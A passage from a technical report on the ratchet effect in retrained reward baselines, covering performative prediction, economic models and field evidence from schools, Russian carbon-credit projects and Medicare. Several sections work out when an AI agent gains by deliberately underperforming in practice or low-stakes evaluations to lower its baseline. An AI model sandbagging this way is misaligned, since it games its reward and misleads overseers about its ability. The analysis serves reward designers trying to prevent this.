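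The simulation supports the general pattern but is weak evidence of how strongly a real agent would react, because a formula generated the applicants' reactions, even though their features came from real people. The applicants also changed only their features, not their chance of default, whereas an agent with a baseline changes the outcome itself. Reliance on simulated reactions is common in the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that measured a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the data each one produced.

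### How often to deploy

A designer can update a model without deploying it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules for a learner that sees one data point at a time. In greedy deployment, the learner releases the new model after every data point. In lazy deployment, it makes many updates before releasing the result. Both schedules converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β.

Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. The feedback reduces the effective curvature of the problem from γ to γ − εβ. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.9, the effective curvature is 0.1, and the bound guarantees the same accuracy only after about 100 times as many deployments as at ε = 0, other things being equal. Lazy deployment avoids much of this slowdown because the data source stays fixed between deployments, so each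 deployed model is close to a full refit.

Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases. Ignoring constant factors, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 releases to bring the expected squared distance down to 0.0001. Lazy deployment needs about 100 if the number of data points in each release grows with the square of the round number, though it may use more data in total.

The first experiment of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues closely resembles a constant baseline. The learner estimates the mean of a noisy outcome whose true mean is 10 + εθ, where θ is the current estimate. The stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 at ε = 0.2 and 100 at ε = 0.9. Greedy deployment did better when the feedback was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. In the credit simulator, greedy deployment likewise did better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment did clearly better at ε = 100, far above the simulator's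 threshold of about 0.01.

Both schedules need step sizes that shrink over time for the learner to converge on noisy data. A running average with a fixed α never stops moving. At α = 0.2, with an agent that does not respond to the baseline, the baseline's variance levels off at one ninth of the noise variance. To tell whether such a baseline has settled, a designer should check whether its average over time is steady.

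### Agents that respond gradually

An agent may need several rounds to adjust to a new baseline. If the data follow a transition map, as in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, the goal of retraining is a stable pair of a model and a distribution. The distribution stays the same while the designer deploys the model, and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

Memory can make retraining less stable. In one example from the paper, each outcome is

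yₜ = 1 + ε × yₜ₋₁ + ε × bₜ

Full retraining sets the next baseline to the latest outcome, so each change in the baseline is 2ε times the previous one. Retraining therefore converges only if ε is below 1/2, whereas without the memory term it would converge for any ε below 1. A reviewer who measures the response to a baseline change after only one round will underestimate it. At ε = 0.6, for example, raising the baseline by one unit raises the next outcome by 0.6, which looks safe, but if the designer keeps the higher baseline, each outcome feeds into the next and the total rise approaches 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5.

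In other cases memory helps retraining settle. Suppose the agent moves its output only a fifth of the way toward its intended response in each round. If output and baseline start at the same level, full retraining against this slow agent produces the same sequence of baselines as retraining with α = 0.2 against an agent that responds immediately. If the agent's intended response falls from 1 to 0 between baselines of 0.4 and 0.6, as above, full retraining now settles at 0.5.

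The designer could also wait until the agent has finished adjusting before each refit. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* calls this delayed repeated risk minimization and proves that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the transition map is insensitive enough. Retraining every round also converges under very similar conditions, and is guaranteed to do so in fewer rounds. Waiting requires fewer refits, however, and if several groups learn about each new model at different times, the two methods take a similar number of rounds. In the example with ε = 0.6, waiting would make matters worse, because each refit would respond to the full long-run effect of 1.5. Waiting can also be impractically slow. Traffic may adjust to new route predictions within hours, but loan applicants may need years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for slow cases where each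 observation requires a real deployment.

### When the policy changes its own environment

Performative reinforcement learning applies the same ideas to an agent's policy. Deploying a policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, trace the framework to Mandal and colleagues in 2023. In repeated retraining, the designer finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment react, then repeats the process. Under suitable conditions, this converges to a stable policy, which is the best one for the environment it creates. Rank and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 to environments that adjust gradually, with a method that sometimes delays retraining.

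An expectation-relative reward with a retrained baseline fits this framework, because the agent's policy determines the baseline and so the reward for any given outcome. In the running example, a = 1 is the stable policy, since it is the agent's best choice at any fixed baseline. The optimal policy is a = 0, which earns the agent the most reward once the baseline has adjusted to it. A designer who values output would prefer training to stop at the stable policy.

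Most researchers instead prefer the optimal policy to a stable one. Chen and Huang point out that a stable policy can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount, and they propose an algorithm that aims for the optimum. It makes small random changes to the current policy in opposite directions, evaluates each changed policy in the environment it creates, and uses the differences to estimate which direction raises the reward. It then moves the policy part of the way in that direction, keeping a minimum probability on every action. Unlike ordinary retraining, it can therefore find gains that come from changing the environment, including those from lowering a baseline.

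Chen and Huang's guarantee applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the policy, and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. The objective also includes a bonus for random behavior, which must be large relative to how strongly the environment reacts to the policy, so the guaranteed optimum is for the objective with this bonus included. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of policy evaluations grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. In their simulation, the algorithm reached higher rewards than repeated retraining, both with and without the bonus.

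## Calculating what the agent gains by holding its results down

In the running example, how much the agent gains by holding its results down depends on the baseline's update rate α and the agent's discount factor δ. The calculations for that example are original to this report, as are other worked numbers without a named source.

### The value of one extra unit

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of y − b in each period, where the baseline b is a running average that moves a fraction α of the way to each new outcome y.

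If the agent raises today's outcome by one unit, today's reward rises by 1. The next baseline is then higher by α. The average keeps a share 1 − α of its old value at each update, so the following baselines are higher by α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. Each increase comes off a later reward. Discounted to today, the deductions add up to

δα + δ²α(1 − α) + δ³α(1 − α)² + … = δα / (1 − δ(1 − α))

Subtracting this from 1 gives

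marginal reward = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δα)

With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the deductions are 0.45, 0.20, 0.09, 0.04 and so on. They total 0.82, which leaves the agent 0.18 of the unit it produced. The agent sets its marginal cost, a, equal to 0.18.

The table uses δ = 0.9. Its last column compares the agent's average discounted payoff with what it would get by always producing 1.

| Update rate α | Marginal reward, and output a | Output less cost | Agent's gain per period from holding back |
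|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.388 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.405 |

Before discounting, the deductions add up to exactly 1 for any α above zero, so α only determines how soon the agent gives back the whole unit. Slow updating therefore does little to motivate a very patient agent. At δ = 0.99, the marginal reward is only 0.09 even with α = 0.1.

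If the agent doesn't discount but the work ends after a known number of periods, the marginal reward is (1 − α)ⁿ, where n is the number of periods still to come. With α = 0.1, it is 0.35 when ten periods remain and rises to 1 in the last period, when the agent's result can no longer affect a later baseline.

All of this assumes an agent that knows the update rule and plans ahead. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

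### What the cost can stand for

Software doesn't get tired, so the cost a²/2 has to represent something else the agent loses by improving this outcome. The designer may penalize the agent for running time, as Tian and Yang do with their machine-learning scripts. The agent may have a fixed budget of computation to divide among several tasks, so that doing better on one reduces its reward on the others. Training may also include a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

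If there is no such cost and every period counts equally, the running average weakens the agent's incentive to produce but never reverses it. The marginal reward is above zero whenever δ is below 1, so an agent that can produce anything between 0 and 1 for free will produce 1 at every update rate.

This can change, though, if producing output reduces the agent's payoff even slightly. Suppose each unit reduces it by a flat 0.2. With a fixed baseline, the agent still gains 0.8 per unit and produces as much as it can, but with a retrained baseline, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it loses 0.02 per unit and produces nothing.

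### When some periods count more than others

The incentive can reverse if the stakes vary. Suppose the designer multiplies each period's reward by a weight but feeds every outcome into the same running average. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, consider a practice period that counts 0.2, followed by periods that count 1. An extra unit of outcome in practice earns 0.2 and costs 0.82 later, so the marginal reward is

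0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62

The agent now gains by doing badly even if good work takes no effort. If it could also push the outcome below zero, with the same deduction of a²/2 from its payoff, it would choose a = −0.62 and accept a deduction of 0.19 to make its result worse.

The agent gains by underperforming in a period when that period's weight, relative to the later ones, is below the total deduction. This threshold is 0.47 at α = 0.1, 0.82 at α = 0.5 and 0.90 at α = 1, so the stakes do not have to differ much. At α = 1, the baseline repeats the last outcome and only the next period matters, so the agent gains by underperforming whenever the next period counts over 11% more than the current one.

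In a long series of practice periods, the incentive is negative only near the end, because the average gradually forgets the earlier results:

| Practice periods still to come | Marginal reward at α = 0.5 | Marginal reward at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

At α = 0.1, the marginal reward stays negative for the last seven practice periods. A baseline that updates more slowly lowers the peak incentive to underperform but makes the incentive last longer.

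The agent therefore gains from deliberately underperforming in practice and low-stakes evaluation if those results are used to set the baseline for work that counts more. A designer who recalculates the baseline only at fixed dates, from the latest results, can create the same incentive just before each date.

### When the target rule is given

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies, where a factory that met its target usually got a higher one the next year. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) took as given an explicit rule that sets later targets based on current performance. The enterprise in his model chooses its performance over many periods under uncertainty, weighing the higher reward for doing better now against the higher targets that follow.

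The running example has the same two parts. The reward for doing better now is the 1 in the formula, and the cost of higher targets is the 0.82. Economists often discount with an interest rate r instead of a discount factor, where δ = 1/(1 + r). In those terms, the marginal reward in the running example is

r / (r + α)

so an update rate equal to the interest rate halves the incentive. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.11, which is why even α = 0.1 costs the agent almost half of its marginal reward.

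Neither model gives a reason to use such a rule. In the running example, a fixed baseline gives the designer the best possible output, and updating the baseline can only reduce it. Updating becomes useful when the designer doesn't know how productive the agent is.

### A planner that learns about the agent

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) let the planner choose the revision as well. A firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, while the planner knows only the probabilities and sees output but not effort. The planner pays the firm a bonus for each unit of output above a quota, which amounts to an expectation-relative reward with the quota as the baseline. After the first of two periods, the planner updates its beliefs and sets the bonus and quota that are best under them.

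The planner wants to pay the firm no more than necessary, because raising the money has a social cost. If it knew the firm's productivity, it would set the quota so that the firm just breaks even. Otherwise, it has to keep the quota low enough for a low-productivity firm, so a high-productivity firm earns a surplus.

The following numbers use the quadratic cost function from their example. Producing y costs a low-productivity firm y²/2 and a high-productivity firm y²/4, and the two types are equally likely. Each unit of output is worth 1.5 to society, and each unit of money the planner raises costs society 1.5. If the relationship lasted only one period, the planner's best linear scheme would be a bonus of 0.9 and a quota of 0.45.

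| Firm and scheme | Output | Payment | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low productivity, bonus 0.9 and quota 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
| High productivity, same scheme | 1.8 | 1.215 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| High productivity, same scheme, imitating the other firm | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| High productivity, once the planner knows (bonus 1, quota 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the planner offers this scheme in the first period. If the high-productivity firm produces 1.8, it reveals its productivity. The planner then raises the quota from 0.45 to 1, and the firm's second-period surplus is zero. If the firm produces 0.9, it loses 0.2025 now, but the planner learns nothing and repeats the old scheme. The firm then keeps a surplus of 0.405 in the second period, worth 0.3645 today at δ = 0.9. This exceeds the loss, so the firm imitates the low-productivity firm.

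The low-productivity firm has no reason to hold its output down, because the planner leaves it no surplus in the second period whatever it does. It therefore chooses the output that is best for it in the first period.

Freixas and colleagues prove that the outcome always depends on this comparison between the immediate cost of imitation and the surplus it protects. The productive firm always imitates when the cost is low, always reveals itself when the cost is high enough, and chooses at random in between. With this cost function, a higher first-period bonus makes imitation more expensive, because the firm forgoes more pay by producing less. In the numerical example, the firm imitates for any bonus up to about 1.21 and reveals itself for certain only above about 1.34. A fully informed planner would pay a bonus of 1.

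In return, the planner learns the firm's productivity. This raises the social value of the second period from 1.01 to 1.13 in the example, because the planner can stop overpaying the productive firm and restore the full bonus. Freixas and colleagues show more generally that second-period welfare rises with the share of productive firms that reveal themselves. They also show that the planner's best first-period bonus is at least as high as in a one-period problem, provided that imitation gets more expensive as the bonus rises.

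The planner may even offer terms that a low-productivity firm cannot profitably accept. A productive firm would then have to produce nothing to pass for an unproductive one, which is less tempting than producing a little. This can be the best policy even when the planner would want both firms to operate if there were only one period. A designer would do the equivalent by dropping weaker agents to learn more about the strong ones.

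### Many levels of ability

If a firm can have only two possible levels of efficiency, a large enough bonus can reveal which one it has. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, let efficiency take any value in a range. In their model, a regulator pays a firm for a project in each of two periods and sees only the project's cost, which is lower if the firm is more efficient or tries harder. They prove that no first-period payment scheme can make every firm reveal its efficiency.

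A firm gains by pretending to be slightly less efficient than it is, because it loses little now and earns more later. Suppose that effort e costs the firm e²/2 and that the firm keeps every unit it saves, so its best effort is 1. If it imitates a firm whose costs are 0.1 higher, it reduces its effort to 0.9. It loses 0.1 in payment but saves 0.095 in effort, for a net loss of 0.005. In the second period, the regulator sets a target at which the less efficient firm would just break even with an effort of 1. The imitator meets it with an effort of 0.9 and keeps 0.095, which is worth 0.086 today at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Halving the pretense to 0.05 cuts the loss to a quarter but the gain only to about half, so some pretense is always profitable.

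The regulator could pay more for low costs in the first period, but a firm could then imitate a slightly more efficient one, collect the extra pay and quit before the regulator imposes the harder terms. The proof relies on the firm being able to quit, so the result does not apply directly to an AI agent that cannot refuse its next task.

The regulator can learn only coarse information about firms. When effort has a quadratic cost and firms sort themselves into ordered groups, the cost levels of any two groups must differ by at least δ divided by the curvature of the effort cost. With the numbers above, this minimum gap is 0.9. If firms differ by much less than this, the regulator's best simple scheme is a single cost target for all of them.

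A single target does not necessarily reduce average effort. Laffont and Tirole find that average first-period effort is the same as in the one-period problem when the disutility of effort is quadratic and all efficiency levels in a narrow range are equally likely. But the efficient firms coast, while the least efficient work harder than they would under full information. A designer who watched only the agents' average effort could miss this kind of ratchet effect.

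*Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, by Gerardi and Maestri, extends the problem to potentially infinitely many periods. As both sides become extremely patient, a firm that thinks its worker is unlikely to be productive offers a pooling contract, which is the same for productive and unproductive workers.

The incentive to look weak also depends on what a good reputation brings the agent. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with an agent in Bengt Holmström's work that tries to prove it is efficient, because it works in a competitive market where pay depends on past performance. An AI agent might have a similar reason to perform well if good results led its developer to use it more and the agent valued that. This could offset some of the loss from a higher baseline.

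### When neither side knows how hard the task is

The agent can gain by holding its results down even if it doesn't know its own ability better than the designer does. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) studies an employer and a worker who both start out unsure whether a job is easy or hard. The worker's only private knowledge is how much effort they have made.

Suppose the employer and the worker both think the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. With effort, the chance of success is 0.8 on an easy job and 0.6 on a hard one. Without effort, the chances are 0.6 and 0.4. The employer expects effort, but the worker secretly makes none.

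| Result | Employer's probability that the job is easy | Worker's probability that the job is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Failure | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Whatever the result, the employer ends up believing the job is harder than the worker believes it is. It therefore offers pay that would be just acceptable for a job that hard, so the worker expects a surplus. In Bhaskar's general model, the worker may become more pessimistic than the employer after some results, but it can then quit to avoid a loss while still gaining after other results.

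The employer can respond with stronger incentives in the first period. But if effort can take any value between none and full, incentives strong enough to prevent slacking make overwork profitable. Bhaskar proves that an employer who leaves the worker no surplus then cannot sustain any intermediate level of effort. Letting the worker keep some surplus can solve the problem.

How much a baseline should respond to results also depends on what the designer already knows. In Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, a superior has an uncertain estimate of the right target and revises it by Bayes' rule after one period. The weight on the new result is

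(variance of the superior's estimate) / (variance of the estimate + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, the weight is 0.5. If the estimate's variance is a ninth of the noise variance, the weight is 0.1. This weight has the same role as α, so the less the superior knows, the more the agent loses later from a good result now. Hwang finds that the agent cuts its effort more when the superior knows less. He also finds that noisier measurement can lessen the problem, because the superior then relies less on the latest result. The problem is also smaller if the superior can recognize part of the agent's extra effort and leave it out of the revision.

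Other evidence about task difficulty therefore helps a designer in two ways. It makes the baseline more accurate, and it reduces the weight that an accurate baseline has to give to the agent's own results.

### Committing to a rule

In the models of Freixas and colleagues and of Laffont and Tirole, the planner or regulator cannot commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. If Laffont and Tirole's regulator could commit, it would offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what the first period revealed. Firms would then have no reason to imitate each other, and the ratchet effect would disappear.

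A planner can commit to a procedure for revising the target rather than to a fixed target. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Holmström that a revision procedure can be better than a fixed scheme despite the ratchet effect. They also point out that a planner able to commit never does worse than one that cannot, because it could promise to follow the strategy it would have used without commitment.

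But a promise works only if the agent believes it, and the planner would do better to break its promise and raise the quota once it has learned that a firm is productive. Freixas and colleagues add that a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's scheme, and that long-term plans are expensive to design when new information keeps arriving. Laffont and Tirole similarly argue that governments cannot bind later administrations and that private contracts cannot cover every new task or technology.

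A designer of AI systems can write the update rule into code, which makes a promise to keep the rule more credible than a planner's, but the designer can usually still change the code. If the designer keeps to the rule and the agent expects this, the marginal reward can be calculated from α, δ and the stakes, as in the running example. If the designer reviews the results and then picks a new α or resets the baseline, the agent's incentive also depends on what the designer can infer about its ability from its results, and a low α no longer guarantees a weak ratchet effect.

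## What happened when people and firms were judged against their own past

The models above assume an agent that knows how its target will change and plans for it, as some people clearly do. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a tire-factory worker from a 1931 study by Stanley Mathewson. Workers there were paid by the piece and had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, so the company cut the rate. After that they made sure to earn no more than $7, although they could have produced much more. This example shows that the ratchet effect exists, but not how large or common it is. Measuring it requires comparing people whose results raise their later targets with similar people whose results do not.

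### A laboratory test

Charness and colleagues ran such a comparison with 159 participants in France. Participants played either firms or skilled workers, and a computer played the unskilled workers. Each worker rented a food stand from a firm and kept the stand's output minus the rent and a cost of effort, so the rent worked like a baseline.

Each round had two stages, the second twice as long as the first. The rent was 15 in the first stage. The firm then saw how much the worker had produced, but not whether the worker was skilled, and chose a rent of 30 or 66 for the second stage. Two thirds of workers were unskilled and would refuse to pay 66, so a firm that could not tell the workers apart did best by charging 30.

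A skilled worker who produced the high output in the first stage earned 35, but could then earn only 34 in the second stage if the firm raised the rent. A skilled worker who produced the low output earned 22.5 in the first stage and up to 70 in the second. Workers could therefore earn 92.5 in total by hiding their skill, compared with 69 by revealing it. Participants first played five single-stage rounds, in which high output could not reduce later earnings.

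| Situation | Skilled workers choosing high output |
|---|---|
| Single stage | 92.9% |
| First of two stages, same firm in both | 37.9% |
| Second of two stages, same firm in both | 94.6% |
| First of two stages, two firms for each worker | 100% |
| First of two stages, two workers for each firm | 88.4% |

The drop from 92.9% to 37.9% is unlikely to reflect boredom or confusion, even though the single-stage rounds always came first, because the same workers went back to high output in the second stage of each round, when their output could no longer raise a later rent. The workers were also right to expect higher rents after high output. Firms charged the high rent after 92.5% of high outputs and only 11.9% of low ones.

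The result depends on only 14 participants, who played skilled workers who stayed with the same firm. Nine of them rarely chose high output in the first stage, four always did, and one seemed to choose almost at random. High output became rarer mainly during the first ten of the 20 rounds, which suggests that participants learned from experience to hold back. Charness and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed their ability even when doing so hurt them later, possibly because the game was too complicated.

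Competition removed most of the effect. With two firms for each worker, a worker could leave a firm that raised the rent. With two workers for each firm, a worker who hid their skill might not be rehired, so they had less to gain from a low rent in the second stage.

### Schools judged on their pupils' earlier scores

North Carolina began paying bonuses for improvements in test scores in the 1996–97 school year. If a school's average gain in reading and mathematics beat its target, the principal and every teacher each received $750. If the gain beat a target 10% higher, they each received $1,500, about 5% of annual pay for a teacher with 13 years of experience. The state calculated each target from the same pupils' scores a year earlier, using a formula whose coefficients it had estimated from 1993 and 1994 data.

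A good result in grade five therefore raised the target for grade six. A school that taught kindergarten to grade eight (K-8) had to meet this higher target itself, whereas pupils at a school that stopped at grade five (K-5) moved to a middle school, which then had to meet it. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2015) used this difference to measure the ratchet effect, with test scores from 1994 to 2005 for about 849 K-5 schools and 97 K-8 schools.

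The table shows how much average scores rose after the bonus began, adjusted for differences between pupils, schools and teachers. The standard deviation of grade-five scores, a measure of their spread, is 16.9 points.

| Grade | Rise at K-5 schools | Rise at K-8 schools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.79 | 6.74 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |

(The differences were calculated before rounding.) K-5 schools had their largest lead in grade five, their last grade, where a good result could no longer raise their own later targets.

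Many K-8 schools are rural, and rural areas may have changed in other ways after 1996. To remove changes that affected all grades equally, Macartney subtracted the grade-four difference from the grade-five one. The remaining difference is 0.99 points, or 5.9% of a standard deviation. His estimates range from 4.7% to 5.9% across specifications. For comparison, he cites estimates that teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation in test scores. The subtraction also removes any ratchet effect that was equally strong in both grades, so the full effect may be larger.

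Part of the effect may come from principals moving their best teachers to grade five rather than getting more effort from everyone, and Macartney finds evidence of such moves. But about half of the effect comes from teachers who had not changed grades since the bonus began, which points to effort. Moving teachers is also a way of gaming the target, so schools were responding to it under either explanation. He finds no sign that the result comes from families with different levels of education moving between schools.

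The comparison with schools that end at grade six is weaker. It gives an effect of 3.9% to 5.6% of a standard deviation with controls, but many of those schools changed which grades they taught during the study. Among schools that kept the same grades, the estimate is no longer statistically significant, partly because only 36 K-6 schools remain. The K-8 result gets stronger under the same restriction.

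Macartney's model adds something that the running example leaves out, which is that good teaching has lasting effects. If a pupil learns more this year, next year's score rises along with next year's target. Suppose that each extra point this year raises next year's target by 1 point and next year's score by 0.8. The school is then only 0.2 points worse off next year. In the two years after that, it is worse off by 0.16 and 0.128, as the pupil's advantage fades. At δ = 0.9 these losses add up to 0.40, so if the reward is linear, a K-8 school keeps 0.60 of each extra point in grade five. Without any lasting effect it would keep 0.10, the same as in the running example at α = 1. (These numbers are an original illustration.)

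The ratchet effect would disappear if the target rose by exactly as much as the pupil's later score. Macartney suggests setting the coefficient to achieve this, although doing so may make the target easier to meet and so weaken the immediate incentive.

Grade two carried no bonus, but its scores set the grade-three targets. This resembles an unrewarded practice period that still affects the baseline. Average grade-two scores barely rose after the reform, while scores in the higher grades rose substantially. This fits the ratchet effect, but schools might also have neglected grade two because it carried no bonus.

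### Factories that produced more waste to destroy

In the school case, good results cost the school something later. Some factories in Russia could raise their baseline and collect the reward immediately.

Under a Kyoto Protocol program called Joint Implementation, companies earned one tradable credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that they cut from their emissions. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that the program counted as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne of it could earn 11,700 credits. A factory's credits depended on how much HFC-23 it would otherwise have released, and its own production determined that amount.

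Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and lets its waste rate rise from 2% to 4%, which is within the usual range. It produces 200 more tonnes of HFC-23, destroys all of it and claims 2.34 million more credits, worth €23.4 million at €10 each. Emissions are the same as if the factory had never made the extra gas.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined three projects at two Russian sites that made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Two of the projects started with rules designed to stop operators from earning credits for extra waste. In June 2011 they dropped those rules, retroactively to January 2010. Waste production rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. The third project never had such rules, and waste production there rose above its historical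 level once the project began.

Kollmuss and colleagues compared each plant's waste production before and after it could earn credits for more waste. They report an excess of 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of all credits issued for periods without safeguards. Most of the increase in waste came from a higher waste rate rather than higher production, so the main rival explanation, that the plants were selling more of their products, does not account for most of it.

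The records are unreliable. In some periods, two of the projects reported destroying more HFC-23 than they had produced. If some of the extra gas never existed, the operators changed their reporting more than their production, but they would still have received the excess credits. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* quotes Kollmuss as saying that the researchers could not prove fraud, and a Russian carbon-market expert, Michael Yulkin, disputed the findings.

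The operators also revised their account of how much HFC-23 the two sites had destroyed before the projects began. They reported some destruction at both sites in the original project documents, but none in the revised documents of 2011. Auditors approved both versions. A designer who sets a baseline from past results therefore needs records that the agent cannot edit.

Similar projects in developing countries under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), another Kyoto Protocol program, had more mixed results. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports on a later study of 19 projects. Some factories had increased refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set their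 baselines, and so received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have canceled out. The total number of credits can therefore be accurate even when individual agents have influenced their own baselines.

### Medicare's spending benchmarks

Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans, uses a similar reward for groups of doctors and hospitals called accountable care organizations. If spending on an organization's patients falls below a benchmark and the organization meets certain quality standards, it can keep a share of the difference. Medicare resets the benchmark when the organization signs a new agreement.

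According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2016), Medicare's older method based an organization's new benchmark on its spending in the three years before the new agreement. An organization that had saved money therefore started again from a lower benchmark.

Suppose that agreements last five years, that the benchmark gives equal weight to each of the three years before an agreement, and that an organization can permanently cut its spending by $100 per patient. It can start in the last year of one agreement or wait until the next one begins. Starting early adds $100 to that year's savings but lowers the next benchmark by about $33 in each of five years, a loss with a present value of $123 at δ = 0.9. The organization keeps the same share of both amounts, so it does better by waiting, even though Medicare would rather have the savings a year earlier.

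CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, changed the reset method to encourage organizations to keep investing in better care (CMS 2016). The new method adjusted the benchmark toward average spending in the organization's region. If the organization's own record counts for 65% of the benchmark, for example, the later reductions are worth only $80, and the organization gains financially by starting early. At the same time, CMS removed an adjustment that credited organizations for past savings, a decision the AHA criticized.

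According to the consulting firm Wakely's *Medicare Shared Savings Program Proposed Updates* (2022), CMS later named the "ratchet effect", in which organizations have to keep beating their own past performance, as one of three concerns behind its proposals that year. Another concern was that a large organization can still influence its benchmark through the regional adjustment, because its own spending affects the regional average.

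The regulations again include a prior savings adjustment. A copy of the rules that CustomsMobile checked for updates in February 2026 lists it with the other provisions for calculating the benchmark, including the regional adjustment and a forecast of spending growth. The current method applies to agreements that began in January 2024 or later. According to NAACOS (2024), a trade association for these organizations, the adjustment depends on average savings per patient over the last three years of the previous agreement, up to a limit. In the example above, adding back the full average savings would raise the next benchmark by the $33 lost to the early start, so the organization would have no reason to wait.

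If Medicare updates benchmarks only by observed spending growth, organizations that slow that growth also slow the rise in their own benchmarks. The growth forecast, called the Accountable Care Prospective Trend, avoids this because it is made in advance, but it can be wrong. In *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care’s Most Successful Providers* (2026), NAACOS claimed that inaccurate forecasts could cost its members over $700 million in shared savings for 2025. NAACOS represents the organizations that would receive this money, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

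An organization may also try to choose which forecast applies to it by timing its renewal. In its 2024 guidance, NAACOS discussed whether members should renew at once or wait for a better forecast, and warned that the timing would be difficult. The renewal date can matter a lot because projections can change substantially. NAACOS showed that the government's five-year projections of annual growth in a related Medicare measure rose from 2.8% in 2014 to 6.9% in 2021, then fell to 5.5% in 2023.

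The Medicare rules show the incentive and the attempts to fix it, but not how much organizations held back. To estimate that, a researcher would have to separate deliberate delay from other causes of spending changes, such as sicker patients or higher prices.

### Managers whose targets rose without getting harder

A target can rise after good performance without discouraging anyone. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) studied high-level managers and executives using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. As in earlier research, they found strong evidence that firms raise targets after good results. But they argue that the tests used in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect when there are only ordinary target revisions.

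Suppose a manager's sales rise from 100 to 110 because the market has grown. The firm expects the growth to last and raises the target from 100 to 108. It would have done so however hard the manager had worked, so the manager had no reason to hold back. A researcher who looked only at sales and targets would still see a good year followed by a higher target.

Matějka and colleagues therefore tested whether past performance changes how difficult managers think their targets are. If good results make later targets harder to reach, managers have a reason to avoid good results. But good performance in one period went with a decrease in perceived difficulty in the next, so Matějka and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a ratchet effect.

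This pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where firms could make more credible long-term commitments. The second finding agrees with the theory that credible commitments weaken the ratchet effect.

Success could also have made managers more confident, so the same target felt easier. An agent can also have an easier target and still have an incentive to hold back, at least when a formula sets the baseline. Suppose a new tool permanently raises an agent's results by one unit at no cost. With α = 0.5, the next baseline rises by only half a unit, so the agent finds it easier to beat. Yet at δ = 0.9, any further unit the agent produces through effort still earns it only 0.18 in total. The comparison reveals the incentive only if the good results came from extra effort. A reviewer should therefore ask what would have happened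 to the baseline if the agent had worked less, other things being equal.

### What carries over to AI agents

Human studies confirm that people respond to how their current results affect later targets, but the effect sizes do not transfer to other agents. The gap of 5.9% of a standard deviation in test scores depends on how hard teachers find extra work, how much they value the bonus and how long their pupils stay. A designer has to estimate the corresponding quantities for their own agent.

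One major difference between these workers and a trained model is foresight. The workers in the experiment knew that firms would see their output before setting the next rent, but many still needed several rounds to learn to hold back. A trained model may have no information that its baseline is retrained, and its training may never connect a good result with a lower reward in a later episode. Such a model has no more reason to hold back than the agent in the running example that ignores retraining.

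Teachers also have to work harder to teach better, whereas a trained model may produce a good result as easily as a bad one. If it does, retraining the baseline need not lower the model's output. The school results are therefore most relevant to agents that give something up for better results, such as computing time they could spend on other rewarded tasks.

An AI agent's improvements may also last longer than a teacher's effect on a pupil. If a coding agent writes a tool it can reuse, its baseline will rise, but its later results will too, so it keeps more of the reward than it would for a one-time effort. A retrained baseline therefore discourages lasting improvements less than it discourages work the agent has to repeat every time.

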